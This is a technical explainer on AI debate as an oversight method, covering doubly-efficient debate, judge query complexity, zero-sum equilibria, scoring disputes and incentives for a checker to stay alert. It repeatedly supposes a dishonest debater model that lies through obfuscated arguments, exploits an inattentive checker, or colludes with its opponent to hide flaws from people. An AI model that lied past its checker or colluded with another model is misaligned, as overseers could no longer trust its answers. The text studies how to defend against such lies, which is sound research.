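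The factoring trick fails here because Alice can't choose how to split the question. If $M$ is an efficient primality test, she has to write out that test, and Bob can run it as easily as she can. If $M$ instead searches every interval for factors, both honest debaters have to carry out the whole search, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful in practice for a large $N$.

Recursion is still possible when Bob can rerun the procedure. In another protocol from the same paper, Alice gives the state of the computation at its midpoint, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this until one step is left, which takes about 20 rounds for a million-step computation. This resembles the prime-counting debate, except that Bob finds each false half by running a computation of feasible length.

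Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover problems where Alice has to propose a solution and argue for it. In these problems, the honest strategy receives a checkable solution and argument as input. The theorem guarantees that Alice can defend them efficiently, but it doesn't show how she would find them.

Human judgments vary, so a further protocol has Alice predict how likely a person is to answer "yes". Suppose the instructions call for excluding studies with clear methodological flaws, and Alice says that three quarters of people would see such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters and compares their answers with her prediction. The number of judgments needed depends on a quantity $K$, which measures how strongly small changes in the human answers can affect the final result. It doesn't grow with the length of the procedure, but it can still be too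 large to collect in practice. With the constants in the published protocol and $K=1$, settling one dispute takes about 20 million samples of human judgment, though a tighter analysis could presumably reduce this a great deal.

The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is the length of the written argument. In the pull request example, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The judge reads only a small part of this, but Alice has to write all of it. A model may also have learned shortcuts that people can't check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of an efficient rule of thumb learned from training data. If the only argument for it that a person could follow were about as long as the entire training dataset, efficiency relative to that argument would be of little use.

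Expanding only the disputed parts would shorten the argument, but it would make obfuscated arguments possible again. Suppose a model's reasoning has 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. A full explanation takes a million steps. If Bob picks one of the model's steps and Alice explains only that one, she writes just 2,000 steps in total. Obfuscation becomes possible because the first 1,000 steps may include claims that neither debater can assess.

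### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to debaters with unlimited computing power and examines how little the judge needs to read. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes/no question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. The debate itself may be much longer.

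A number of bits proportional to $\log n$ is provably enough for every problem in PSPACE, where $n$ is the length of the question. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows the judge some fixed extra information for each input length. The proof starts from the 2018 debate, in which the judge runs a polynomial-time algorithm at the end. It then moves most of the judge's work to the debaters.

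1. The debaters hold the original debate.
2. Alice writes out the judge's final calculation as a circuit of $m$ simple logic gates, giving the value of every gate.
3. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or to the final output if it favours him.
4. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes $\log_2 m$ bits, and then the values of that gate and its two inputs.

The judge reads $\log_2 m+3$ bits in total, or about 23 for a circuit with a million gates. No protocol can do much better on questions where every bit of the input can matter. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, could reach fewer than $2^\ell$ positions across all possible runs, so it must read about $\log_2 n$ bits for all $n$ input positions to be reachable.

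The paper's headline figure is that the judge reads about 20 bits for a million-bit input, regardless of how hard the problem is. This is slightly too optimistic as a general rule, because the judge's circuit may be larger than the input. If the circuit has $n^3$ gates for an $n$-bit input, the same formula gives about 63 bits. The conclusion that the judge needs to read very little still holds.

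The added steps are easy to play, since Alice only has to evaluate a polynomial-size circuit and Bob can check it gate by gate. However, the debate in the first step still requires all the computing power that the PSPACE theorem assumes, so obfuscated arguments are as much of a problem as before. The debaters must also know the judge's circuit, which isn't available when the judge is a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few bits are enough when debaters have limited computing power or can't see how the judge works.

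### Proofs with a single prover

The single-prover proofs in *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, don't require an honest opponent, but no single-prover method can work efficiently for every computation that consults human judgment. If the result depends on all of 10,000 unpredictable judgments, one false answer can change it, so the verifier has to check them all.

Their main results therefore assume that the computation is *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same if up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers change. With 10,000 answers and $\varepsilon=5\%$, a prover who reports every question correctly but wants to change the result has to falsify more than 500 answers. A random sample of 100 would include at least one false answer with over 99% probability. The simplest protocol, for computations in which no question depends on an earlier answer, combines this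 kind of spot check with two formal proofs.

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question put to human judgment, along with its answer.
2. The prover and verifier run an interactive proof that the record leads to the claimed result. The proof ends with the verifier asking for a few entries.
3. The verifier checks the answers in those entries by asking for the human judgments itself.
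4. In a second interactive proof, the prover shows that the questions in those entries are the ones the computation really asks.

Without the second proof, the prover could record easier questions and answer them truthfully. The number of human judgments is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on how many judgments the whole computation uses. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover also has to commit to its record in advance, and the number of human judgments grows with the number of layers of dependent questions.

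Chen, Kalai and Xi also give more efficient versions based on cryptography, which are secure only against provers limited to polynomial time. One of these applies when the judgments follow a low-degree polynomial. It drops the robustness requirement and queries the source of the judgments only once.

One criticism of debate is that it relies on two models with equal abilities, one of which is truthful. Recursive debates with obfuscated arguments do rely on equal abilities, but doubly-efficient debate does not, because its honest side wins even against a far more powerful opponent. Both rely on a truthful debater, since a lie goes unpunished if nobody points it out. Against a dishonest prover, the single-prover theorems only need the verifier to follow its instructions. For a correct answer to be accepted, they also need a prover capable of carrying out the whole computation and constructing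 the formal proofs. As Li and colleagues point out, these theorems also require an explicit circuit for the computation at the start, whereas a recursive debate can break a problem down as it goes along.

### Replacing the honest algorithm with a trained model

Each of these proofs shows that an honest strategy exists, in some cases by spelling out the algorithm, and then compares it with every possible opponent. None describes a learning process. In doubly-efficient debate, honest Bob is an algorithm that reruns $M$ and compares every step. A programmer could write Bob directly if $M$ were ordinary software, but when $M$ involves human judgment, a trained model has to take his place and predict the judgments.

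Small errors in those predictions can matter a great deal. Suppose Alice's record has 10,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and Bob misjudges each step independently with probability 0.1%. He will almost certainly notice the real error but also suspect about ten correct steps. If he can't tell which suspicion is strongest, he names the right step only about one time in ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very accurate predictions may credit the debaters with too much power, and ask whether approximately correct predictions could be enough.

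The theorems can still help a developer choose between protocols. In a recursive debate with obfuscated arguments, even a well-trained Bob may be unable to expose a lie, so more training against the same kind of argument may not help. In doubly-efficient debate, there is an efficient way to expose every lie, but training still has to find a good enough approximation to it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly claims that provable guarantees are rigorous evidence for preferring one training setup to another, but don't ensure that the trained system behaves as intended.

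## What the zero-sum structure of debate adds

The theorems about optimal play depend on the rules of particular protocols, such as Alice having to write out every step. Irving and colleagues also made debate zero-sum, which has consequences that don't depend on those rules. In any zero-sum game, all equilibria give the players the same payoffs, and combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium. Neither fact guarantees honesty, but they remove some of the difficulties of having many equilibria.

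### The minimax theorem

Suppose Alice has to announce her strategy before Bob chooses his. In rock-paper-scissors, she would lose every time if she announced a fixed move. But if she only has to announce the probability of each move, she can choose one third for each, and Bob gains nothing from knowing this. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same is true of every finite zero-sum game. Let $p$ and $q$ be mixed strategies for Alice and Bob, and let $u(p,q)$ be Alice's average payoff. Then

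$$\max_p\,\min_q\,u(p,q)\;=\;\min_q\,\max_p\,u(p,q).$$

On the left, Alice announces first and Bob replies as well as he can. On the right, Bob announces first. Both sides equal the same number, called the *value* of the game, $v$.

In *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, Roughgarden (2018) proves this with linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. If Alice goes first, she chooses the probabilities that maximise her worst-case payoff, with one constraint for each of Bob's non-random strategies. If Bob goes first, he solves the same problem with the roles reversed, and a standard duality theorem shows that the two problems have the same optimum.

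The theorem covers debates between neural networks, because networks of a fixed size with finite-precision weights can only play a finite, though enormous, number of strategies.

Call a strategy of Alice's *secure* if it earns her at least $v$ against every Bob, and a strategy of Bob's secure if it holds every Alice to at most $v$. By the minimax theorem, both players have secure strategies. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both are secure:

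- If both are secure, Alice earns exactly $v$. No other strategy earns her more against this Bob, and no other Bob can hold her below $v$, so neither side gains by switching.
- If Alice's strategy isn't secure, there are two cases. If she earns less than $v$, she would gain by switching to a secure strategy. If she earns $v$ or more, Bob has some other strategy that holds her below $v$, so he would gain by switching. The same argument works for Bob's strategy.

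It follows that Alice's payoff is $v$ in every equilibrium and that equilibria are *interchangeable*, meaning that any strategy Alice plays in some equilibrium forms an equilibrium with any strategy Bob plays in some equilibrium.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined interchangeability and gave examples of games that lack it. In one, two players each gain 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Both matching pairs are equilibria, but if the players follow different equilibria, each loses 10.

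A developer who uses debate doesn't have this problem. If two training runs each reach an equilibrium, the developer can pair Alice from one run with Bob from the other, and the new pair is also in equilibrium. This is still roughly true if the runs only get close to equilibrium. If no player in the original pairs could gain more than $\eta$ by switching strategies, no player in the new pairs could gain more than $4\eta$.

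### The equilibria of the checking game

In the checking game, suppose Alice lies with probability $p$ and Bob is alert with probability $q$. Alice only loses when she lies and Bob is alert, so her average payoff is

$$u(p,q)=1-pq.$$

1. The value is 1, because Alice can't earn more than 1 and earns 1 against every Bob by being honest.
2. Every strategy of Bob's holds Alice to at most 1, so all of them are secure.
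3. A strategy of Alice's is secure only if $1-pq\ge 1$ for every $q$. Setting $q=1$ gives $p=0$, so only complete honesty is secure.

The equilibria are therefore exactly the pairs in which Alice is always honest, whatever Bob's strategy is. A lying Alice also earns 1 against an inattentive Bob, but that pair isn't an equilibrium because Bob would gain by becoming alert.

Training can reach any of these equilibria without changing the payoffs or whether Alice is honest while the equilibrium lasts. But playing an equilibrium strategy is no evidence that Bob is good at finding flaws. He could be playing one whether he has never found a flaw or finds every flaw, and the difference matters as soon as Alice starts to lie.

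Equal payoffs don't imply equal honesty either. Suppose Alice can also tell a lie that no Bob can expose, such as one hidden in an obfuscated argument. This lie earns her 1 against every Bob, so it is secure too. The value is still 1, but now there are equilibria in which Alice always lies. To exclude them, the protocol needs soundness, which the zero-sum structure doesn't provide.

Payoffs are even less informative in a symmetric debate, where both sides propose answers under the same rules and the value of the game is one half for each. A model that debates a copy of itself wins half the time on average, whether the copies are honest or misleading.

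### From one Bob per Alice to one Bob for all

If every lying Alice loses to some Bob, the minimax theorem can sometimes show that a single Bob beats every lying Alice. *A New Approximate Min-Max Theorem with Applications in Cryptography* (Skórski, 2015) describes how cryptographers use this technique. In a debate, the argument would go as follows.

1. Show that for every *mixture* of lying Alices, some Bob catches the lie with probability at least $c$.
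2. This means Bob can achieve $c$ if Alice announces her mixed strategy first.
3. By the minimax theorem, he can also achieve $c$ if he announces first. So a single mixed strategy of Bob's catches every lying Alice with probability at least $c$.

For example, suppose that Alice hides one flaw in a program with ten files, and Bob only has time to read three. If Alice always uses the same file, a Bob who always reads that file is certain to catch her. But if she picks a file at random, no Bob catches her more than 30% of the time. Against any mixture, Bob can catch her at least 30% of the time by reading the three files she is most likely to use. The theorem then gives a single Bob who catches every Alice at least 30% of the time, and he does it by reading three files at random. Changing the order of the quantifiers reduces the guarantee from 100% to 30%, because only the lower figure holds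 against mixtures.

Bob needs a good reply to every mixture of Alices, and the hard part is usually that each reply has to stay within his computational limits. This condition fails for the Alices with secret 30-digit numbers.

The mixed Bob whose existence the theorem guarantees must also be small enough to run. Mixing efficient algorithms can produce an inefficient one, because the mixture may have to store and choose between a vast number of them. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, limit how bad this can get. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and Alice has $N$ possible strategies, Bob can get within $\epsilon$ of the value by choosing uniformly from a list of about

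$$\frac{\ln N}{2\epsilon^2}$$

strategies. This is a huge saving compared with a mixture that might involve every possible Bob. Even so, if Alice is a network with a billion 16-bit weights and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a list of about 550 billion Bobs. That figure is only an upper limit, and many mixtures have much shorter descriptions, such as "read three files at random".

Another option is to accept a guarantee against weaker opponents. Skórski illustrates this with a result about circuits that try to compute a yes/no function. Suppose every circuit up to some size gets at least 1% of inputs wrong, though different circuits may fail on different inputs. Then there is one fixed set, containing 2% of the inputs, on which all sufficiently small circuits do little better than guessing. Limiting their success rate on that set to 55% requires a size limit several hundred times smaller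 than the original, up to a constant factor. A similar result for debate might give a single Bob who is reliable only against Alices much smaller than those the original theorem covered.

The soundness theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues for prover-estimator debate constructs a Bob for each Alice, but only once that Alice is fixed. To swap the quantifiers and get one Bob that works against every Alice, one would have to show that a Bob of similar size also exists for every mixture of Alices. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by applying linear programming duality on a much smaller scale. Their Bob randomly chooses which subclaim to check, with probabilities he calculates from the argument Alice has just written. He doesn't need to know how she chose that argument, so the same Bob works against every Alice.

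### When debate stops being zero-sum

Ordinary changes to a protocol can stop it from being zero-sum. Suppose being alert in the checking game lowers Bob's payoff by a small amount $k$, perhaps because the developer penalises him for using computation. His average payoff is now $q(p-k)$, while Alice's is still $1-pq$. If Bob is alert with any positive probability, Alice does best by being honest, but then Bob does better by not checking. So Bob never checks in equilibrium, and Alice may lie with any probability up to $k$. With $k=0.1$, Alice can lie in one debate out of ten in equilibrium, whereas without the penalty she could never lie.

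The equilibria of this modified game are still interchangeable. Since the cost depends only on Bob's strategy, the developer could add the same amount to Alice's payoff without changing her incentives, and the payoffs would again sum to a constant. So a game can keep the convenient mathematical properties of zero-sum games and still lose its honest-only equilibria.

Penalties that depend on what both players do can cause a different problem. If both debaters lose points for every round, both benefit from a short debate, and Bob may let a flaw pass if explaining it would take too long. Taking points only from Bob and giving them to Alice would keep the total constant, but it would also reward her for prolonging the debate.

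Training with exactly opposed rewards could still produce two debaters that share an aim outside the debate, such as keeping a certain kind of flaw hidden from people. The minimax theorem assumes that the players' actual aims are opposed, so it would tell us little about how these debaters behave. Differences in belief can have a similar effect, because two debaters may both prefer a confused judge if each expects the confusion to help it win.

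### The dispute over scoring

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argued for giving up zero-sum payoffs. He assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation that would show a person why it is bad. He worries that a debater who is fairly losing has no reason to concede. If misleading objections are always available, the debater can keep making them, and whoever happens to speak last wins. A liar who continues therefore has about an even chance of winning, while one who concedes is certain to lose.

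Scoring each objection separately doesn't solve this if the two sides' points add up to zero. The table shows the average score from making an objection, compared with 0 for conceding. Here $p$ is the probability that the debate ends before the other side can refute a false objection, and $r$ is the probability that the other side defeats a true objection with a misleading reply.

| Points for a convincing objection, and for the argument it defeats | False objection | True objection |
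|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 (zero-sum) | $p$ | $1-r$ |
| +1 and −2 (Demski's proposal) | $2p-1$ | $1-2r$ |

Zero-sum scoring gives a debater an incentive to make a false objection whenever there is some chance that the debate will end before the opponent can reply. Demski's larger penalty removes this incentive unless the debate is likely to end before the reply, but it also discourages true objections when misleading replies succeed more than half the time.

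Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that Alice could open with a lie and Bob would concede, because pointing out the lie would expose him to a misleading reply and a loss of 2 points. With zero-sum scoring, he would at least have objected. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem. The essay also quotes Vojtěch Kovařík's more general warning about rewards that aren't fully opposed. Suppose pointing out a flaw raises a debater's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but will keep quiet if confusion makes both sides lose.

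Shah also argued that zero-sum debate already has an honest equilibrium. If honest arguments eventually reach a point where no misleading objection is left, and the debate is long enough to get there, an honest Alice always has the last word and wins. In a symmetric debate, where both sides answer at once, honesty wins at least half the time against any opponent. Since the value of such a game is one half, honesty guarantees that value and is therefore an equilibrium strategy. But Shah's argument requires the debate to follow a disputed claim down into its supporting arguments. Demski pointed out that a dishonest debater who can change the subject might instead build an endless argument.

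Demski accepted that the honest equilibrium exists but called it "extremely weak". If misleading objections never run out, a debater who would otherwise concede does just as well by lying, and does better if the opponent sometimes fails to respond. Shah replied that no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium if every statement, true or false, has a convincing objection, because then nothing in the game distinguishes honest players from dishonest ones.

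This led Demski to concede that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring. It helps only if misleading objections are nearly always available, and then no scoring rule makes the equilibria reliably honest. He still thought that lies might be harder to *find* than true objections during training, even if both always exist. But if so, a dishonest debater will also struggle to keep arguing under zero-sum scoring, and the extra penalty is probably unnecessary. The disagreement was therefore mostly about how good the judge is and how hard it is to find convincing lies, and no choice of payoffs can settle those questions.

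Demski had another reason for wanting both debaters to be honest. A developer with a tool that detected lying inside a model would naturally penalise lies directly. In a debate where Bob must defend a rival answer, this would leave him with nothing to say whenever Alice is right. This problem comes from making Bob defend an answer, not from the payoffs adding up to a constant. In the checking game, an honest Bob who finds no flaw can say so and accept a payoff of 0.

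## Challenges that never arise when the answer is honest

In the checking game, an honest Alice and an inattentive Bob are in equilibrium. Bob never sees a false claim, so being unable to handle one doesn't lower his payoff. But while Bob is inattentive, Alice's payoffs give her no reason to stay honest.

Game theorists distinguish an equilibrium from its *equilibrium path*, the moves that occur when both players follow their strategies. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, explains that replies off the path still affect what happens on it, because a threat can influence a player even if nobody carries it out. Bob's ability to refute lies is a threat of this kind. If it works perfectly, Alice never lies, so Bob never uses it.

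### Credible threats

In Rasmusen's example, a firm considers entering a monopolist's market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the monopolist earns 300. If it enters, the monopolist can either share the market, which gives the firm 40 and the monopolist 50, or start a price war, which gives the firm −10 and the monopolist 0. Suppose the monopolist threatens a price war and the firm stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium, since the monopolist never has to fight. But if the firm did enter, the monopolist would do better by sharing, so the threat isn't credible.

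*Subgame perfection*, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out such equilibria. A subgame is the rest of the game from any position that the player moving there can identify. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the ones the players never reach.

A small recursive debate about how many primes there are from 13 to 16 shows what this requires of Bob. The right answer is one, since only 13 is prime.

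1. Alice gives a count for 13–14 and a count for 15–16, which add up to her answer.
2. Bob concedes or disputes one of the counts.
3. If he disputes one, Alice says which of the two numbers in that range are prime. Her statements must match her count.
4. Bob picks one of the two numbers and the judge tests it. Bob gets 1 if Alice's statement about it is false. Otherwise, or if he concedes, Alice gets 1.

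We can solve this game by starting at the end:

- **Step 4:** if Alice has made a false statement about either number, Bob wins by picking that number. If both statements are true, he loses.
- **Step 3:** if the disputed count is right, Alice can tell the truth and win. If it is wrong, at least one of her statements must be false, so she loses.
- **Step 2:** if either count is wrong, Bob wins by disputing it. If both are right, he loses whatever he does.
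- **Step 1:** Alice wins if both counts are right and loses otherwise, so she gives the right counts.

Every Bob forms a Nash equilibrium with an honest Alice here. Subgame perfection leaves only the Bobs who would win from every position in which Alice has said something false. It rules out a Bob who always concedes and one who disputes the incorrect count but then picks a number at random.

### Trembling hands

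Subgame perfection doesn't help in the original checking game. Bob has to decide whether to search for a flaw before he knows whether there is one, so no subgame starts after a lie. Rasmusen notes that when players can't see everything that has happened, the only subgame is often the whole game, and then subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium.

Selten proposed a stricter condition in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). Suppose each player's hand sometimes "trembles", so every possible move has at least a tiny probability. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the trembles shrink to zero. Selten proved that every finite game in which players don't forget what they knew and did has at least one such equilibrium.

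In the checking game, if Alice lies by accident with probability $\epsilon$, an alert Bob earns $\epsilon$ and an inattentive Bob earns 0. So the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium has an honest Alice and an alert Bob. In the prime-counting debate, trembling-hand perfection also rules out a Bob who refutes every lie but concedes when both counts are right. He should dispute the count for 13–14 instead, in case Alice slips and names 14 rather than 13 as the prime.

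| Bob's strategy against honest Alice in the prime-counting debate | Nash | Subgame perfect | Trembling-hand perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always concedes | yes | no | no |
| Disputes a wrong count, then picks a number at random | yes | no | no |
| Refutes every lie, concedes if both counts are right | yes | yes | no |
| Refutes every lie, disputes 13–14 if both counts are right | yes | yes | yes |

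Both refinements assume that Bob is able to play the winning strategy. This requires him to count the primes correctly even in debates that have never occurred, which can be infeasible for large ranges. If none of Bob's available strategies can expose a certain lie, an equilibrium in which Alice tells that lie can pass both tests, because the refinements exclude only a Bob who could refute a lie but wouldn't.

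They also aren't reliable predictions of what players learn. In *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response* (Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten, 2025), 378 people repeatedly played a three-player game that Selten designed to illustrate trembling-hand perfection. Some of its equilibria hold only because a player who never gets to move would reply badly if he did. The outcome of these equilibria, which Selten wanted to exclude, occurred in 37–73% of plays, depending on the set-up, while the trembling-hand perfect outcome occurred in only 10–17%. Groups didn't converge on the trembling-hand perfect equilibrium even after more than a hundred rounds. This is only weak evidence about debate, because these players could all earn more by avoiding that equilibrium, and debaters in a zero-sum game have no such shared interest.

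### Few lies to learn from

If Alice lies in 1% of training debates and there are a thousand equally common kinds of lie, Bob sees each kind about once in 100,000 debates. In the 99% of debates where Alice is honest, Bob should lose whatever he says, so his rewards there don't teach him which challenges would expose a lie.

Bob's skill could also decay because his weights keep changing for other reasons. For example, if the same model plays both roles, training Alice also changes Bob. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to "dishonest fluctuations". Training would then reward lying again. They did not test whether this happens.

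Some experimental evidence comes from a related game. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a language model to write answers that a critic couldn't tell apart from an expert's. They point out that as the answers approach the expert's, a critic who sees one answer at a time can only guess, which makes the model's rewards noisy and uninformative, and they found that training with such a critic was unstable. Their final method shows the critic both answers and lets it declare a tie. It also keeps a *replay buffer* of all past answers, so that the critic keeps practising on mistakes the model no longer makes. The analogy with debate is imperfect, because this critic has nothing left to find once the model matches the expert, whereas Bob is still needed in case Alice starts lying again.

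Decay is hard to study while Alice still makes many mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both Alice and Bob on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held roughly steady for much longer than it did without a critic. However, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at about 75%, so Bob still had plenty of wrong answers to criticise. Early runs had a different failure, in which Bob had no word limit and learned to win almost every debate by writing long critiques, so he must have been defeating many correct answers.

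Another way to give Bob practice is to train a model to produce errors. *SPC* (2025) trains a "sneaky generator" to replace correct steps in a solution with wrong ones. To check that a replacement is wrong, the method has a model complete the solution several times from each version. It keeps the pair only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do.

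But a model that produces errors may run out of persuasive ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a "sneaky" prover writes wrong solutions meant to convince a verifier, which then trains on them. Over successive rounds, it became harder for the prover to write convincing wrong solutions. This is a good sign for the verifier, but it also makes fresh examples of persuasive errors scarce. Keeping old examples in a replay buffer would help, though only against similar errors.

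### When checking has a cost

So far, being alert has not lowered Bob's payoff. Now suppose that checking an answer lowers it by 0.05 and catching a lie raises it by 1. As with the earlier penalty for computation, he then checks only if Alice's probability of lying, $p$, is above 5%.

His threat to look for lies isn't credible when he expects very few. If he has already found one, his threat to expose it is still credible, because the search has already reduced his payoff by 0.05 and showing the flaw to the judge earns him 1.

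If honest work costs Alice nothing extra, Bob never checks in equilibrium. But suppose it costs her 0.1. If Bob always checks, she is honest, so he does better by not checking. If he never checks, she lies, so he does better by checking. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed:

- Alice earns 0.9 by being honest and $1-q$ by lying, where $q$ is the probability that Bob checks. These are equal when $q=0.1$.
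- Bob is indifferent between checking and not checking when $p=0.05$.

Alice lies in 5% of debates and Bob checks 10% of them, so a lie gets through in 4.5% of all debates. Bob never misses a flaw when he looks, and the judge never makes a mistake, but the protocol still rewards some lies.

### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists met the same problem when checking computations done by someone else. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a user sends a program to several cloud servers. If their answers differ, the servers narrow the disagreement down to a single step that the user can check. The user gets the right answer as long as one server is honest. Every server runs the program from the start, so an honest one doesn't have to decide whether errors are worth looking for.

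Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, argue that this assumption is too strong for a public network, where nobody can be expected to keep doing unpaid work. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain and check. The people running these computers may skip the checking because it takes time they could spend earning rewards, a problem known as the *verifier's dilemma*. Teutsch and Reitwießner blame it for a 2015 incident that temporarily disrupted the Bitcoin network.

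Optimistic rollups are especially exposed to the dilemma. They process transactions outside the main blockchain and post only the results, which stand unless somebody proves them false within a set period. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) explains that if there are never any errors, a checker who earns money only by finding them has no reason to check.

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyse this as a checking game. Let $C$ be the cost of checking, $R$ the deposit that a caught liar pays to the checker, $L$ the checker's loss if a lie gets through, and $U$ the liar's gain from it. In equilibrium,

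$$\Pr(\text{lie})=\frac{C}{R+L},\qquad \Pr(\text{check})=\frac{U}{R+U}.$$

A larger reward $R$ makes checking less frequent, because the liar pays it and so lies less often. Mamageishvili and Felten give an example with a checking cost of \$1, a deposit of \$1 million, a checker's stake of \$100,000 and \$1 billion to steal. Someone then attempts a lie about once in 1.1 million claims, and the checker misses about one lie in a thousand. Even at these low rates, the expected loss is about 91 cents per claim, nearly as much as the cost of checking. In their model, adding checkers makes lies more frequent. The checkers share the reward, so each checks less often, and the chance that at least one checks stays the same.

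### Planted errors and random audits

Paying people to take part in checking doesn't ensure that they check carefully, and rewarding them for finding errors works only if they expect errors to exist. TrueBit, Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, therefore creates some. In about one in a thousand tasks, chosen at random, it forces the solver to submit a wrong answer, and anyone who reports the error wins a jackpot. To cover the cost of checking the other 999 tasks, the jackpot has to be at least a thousand times the cost of checking one.

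In the debate example, if the developer planted lies in slightly more than 5% of debates and Bob couldn't tell which ones, he would always check. Alice would then do best by always being honest. If the developer planted lies at TrueBit's rate of one in a thousand, catching one would have to earn Bob more than 50 instead of 1. Such rare and large rewards would probably make training very noisy.

TrueBit's designers estimate that checking would add 500–5000% to the cost of a task. They also had to guard against collusion. For example, the total jackpot halves with each additional person who reports the same error, so people gain nothing by reporting it under several names. But an attacker could then report a forced error a hundred times, leaving almost nothing for honest checkers, and submit a false answer once those checkers have given up. To prevent this, the designers have checkers choose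 tasks at random and pay for several checkers per task.

A developer who runs both debaters can avoid most of these problems, but Bob might learn to recognise planted lies by their style and remain poor at finding real ones. TrueBit doesn't have this problem because its checkers rerun the program, which exposes any error, planted or not.

Another remedy is to reward the work of checking even when there is nothing to find. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) concludes that guaranteeing constant checking requires either this or penalties for inaction. The difficulty is proving that someone has done the work. Mamageishvili and Felten propose a random audit that works as follows:

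1. Before revealing the result of a computation, the person who ran it sends each checker a challenge.
2. The checker combines the challenge, a private key and the result of the computation in a formula that gives an unpredictable number.
3. If the number is below a threshold, the checker must respond. Otherwise the checker must stay silent.

A checker must run the computation to know whether to respond. If a correct response earns 1 after expenses, missing a required one costs 1, and checking costs 0.05, then requiring a response more than 2.5% of the time is enough to make checking worthwhile. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) similarly replaces forced errors and jackpots with proofs that each solver ran the computation independently.

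These audits work because a computation has one exact result that is hard to guess, but a review of an argument has no such result. Bob could report that he looked for flaws and found none, and the judge would have no simple way to tell whether he had looked carefully. Checkers on a public blockchain have to pay for their own computers, but a developer can stop penalizing Bob for the computation he uses. That removes his incentive to skip checks, but it doesn't give him more lies to practise on.

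### Examining a subclaim every time

In the prime-counting debate, Bob may concede when Alice is honest, so the judge may have nothing to check. This saves the judge time, but nobody sees how Bob would handle a lie. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob chooses subclaims at random in every run, and the judge checks the last one. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, so he does the same thing after a lie as in an honest debate. In the 2018 protocol, he has to find the false subclaim himself.

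Random selection catches only some lies in each run. With two levels and a chance of at least 1/4 of picking a false subclaim at each, Bob exposes a wrong answer at least 1/16 of the time. If honest work lowers Alice's payoff by 0.1, a 1/16 chance of losing isn't enough to deter her from lying. Two independent runs raise the chance of exposure to about 12%, which is enough if she loses whenever either run exposes her, but each run takes some of the judge's time.

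Rewards alone wouldn't keep a trained Bob choosing at random. Against an honest Alice, every subclaim he picks earns him 0, so he might start always choosing the same one, and she could then safely lie in the other subclaims. The developer can prevent this by having ordinary software pick the subclaim, since the probabilities depend only on Alice's written argument and the agreed rule for combining its subclaims.

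## Who commits first in prover-verifier games

Bob's inattention does more harm when he commits to a strategy first and Alice can adapt to it than when Alice commits first. Committing first means keeping a strategy fixed while the other player adapts to it, regardless of who speaks first in the exchange. In training, a developer can create this order by freezing one model's weights and training the other model against it.

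### The checking game in three orders

Alice lies with probability $p$ and Bob is alert with probability $q$, so Alice earns $1-pq$ and Bob earns $pq$.

- **Alice commits first.** If she lies at all, Bob's best reply is to be always alert, and she earns $1-p$. If she never lies, she earns 1 whatever he does. Honesty is strictly best for her.
- **Both choose at once.** Alice is honest in every equilibrium, but against an inattentive Bob honesty only ties with lying.
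- **Bob commits first.** If he is ever alert, Alice's best reply is honesty and he earns 0. If he is never alert, all of her strategies earn 1, including lying every time, and he still earns 0. He loses nothing by being inattentive, so an inattentive Bob and a lying Alice are among the equilibrium outcomes.

Alice earns 1 and Bob earns 0 in all three cases, as the minimax theorem requires, but her answers can be very different.

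When Bob commits to being inattentive, Alice is indifferent between several replies, and the outcome depends on which one she chooses. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) notes that such ties can give a game many Stackelberg equilibria, and that many papers assume the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. That assumption doesn't determine Alice's choice here, because all her best replies give Bob the same payoff.

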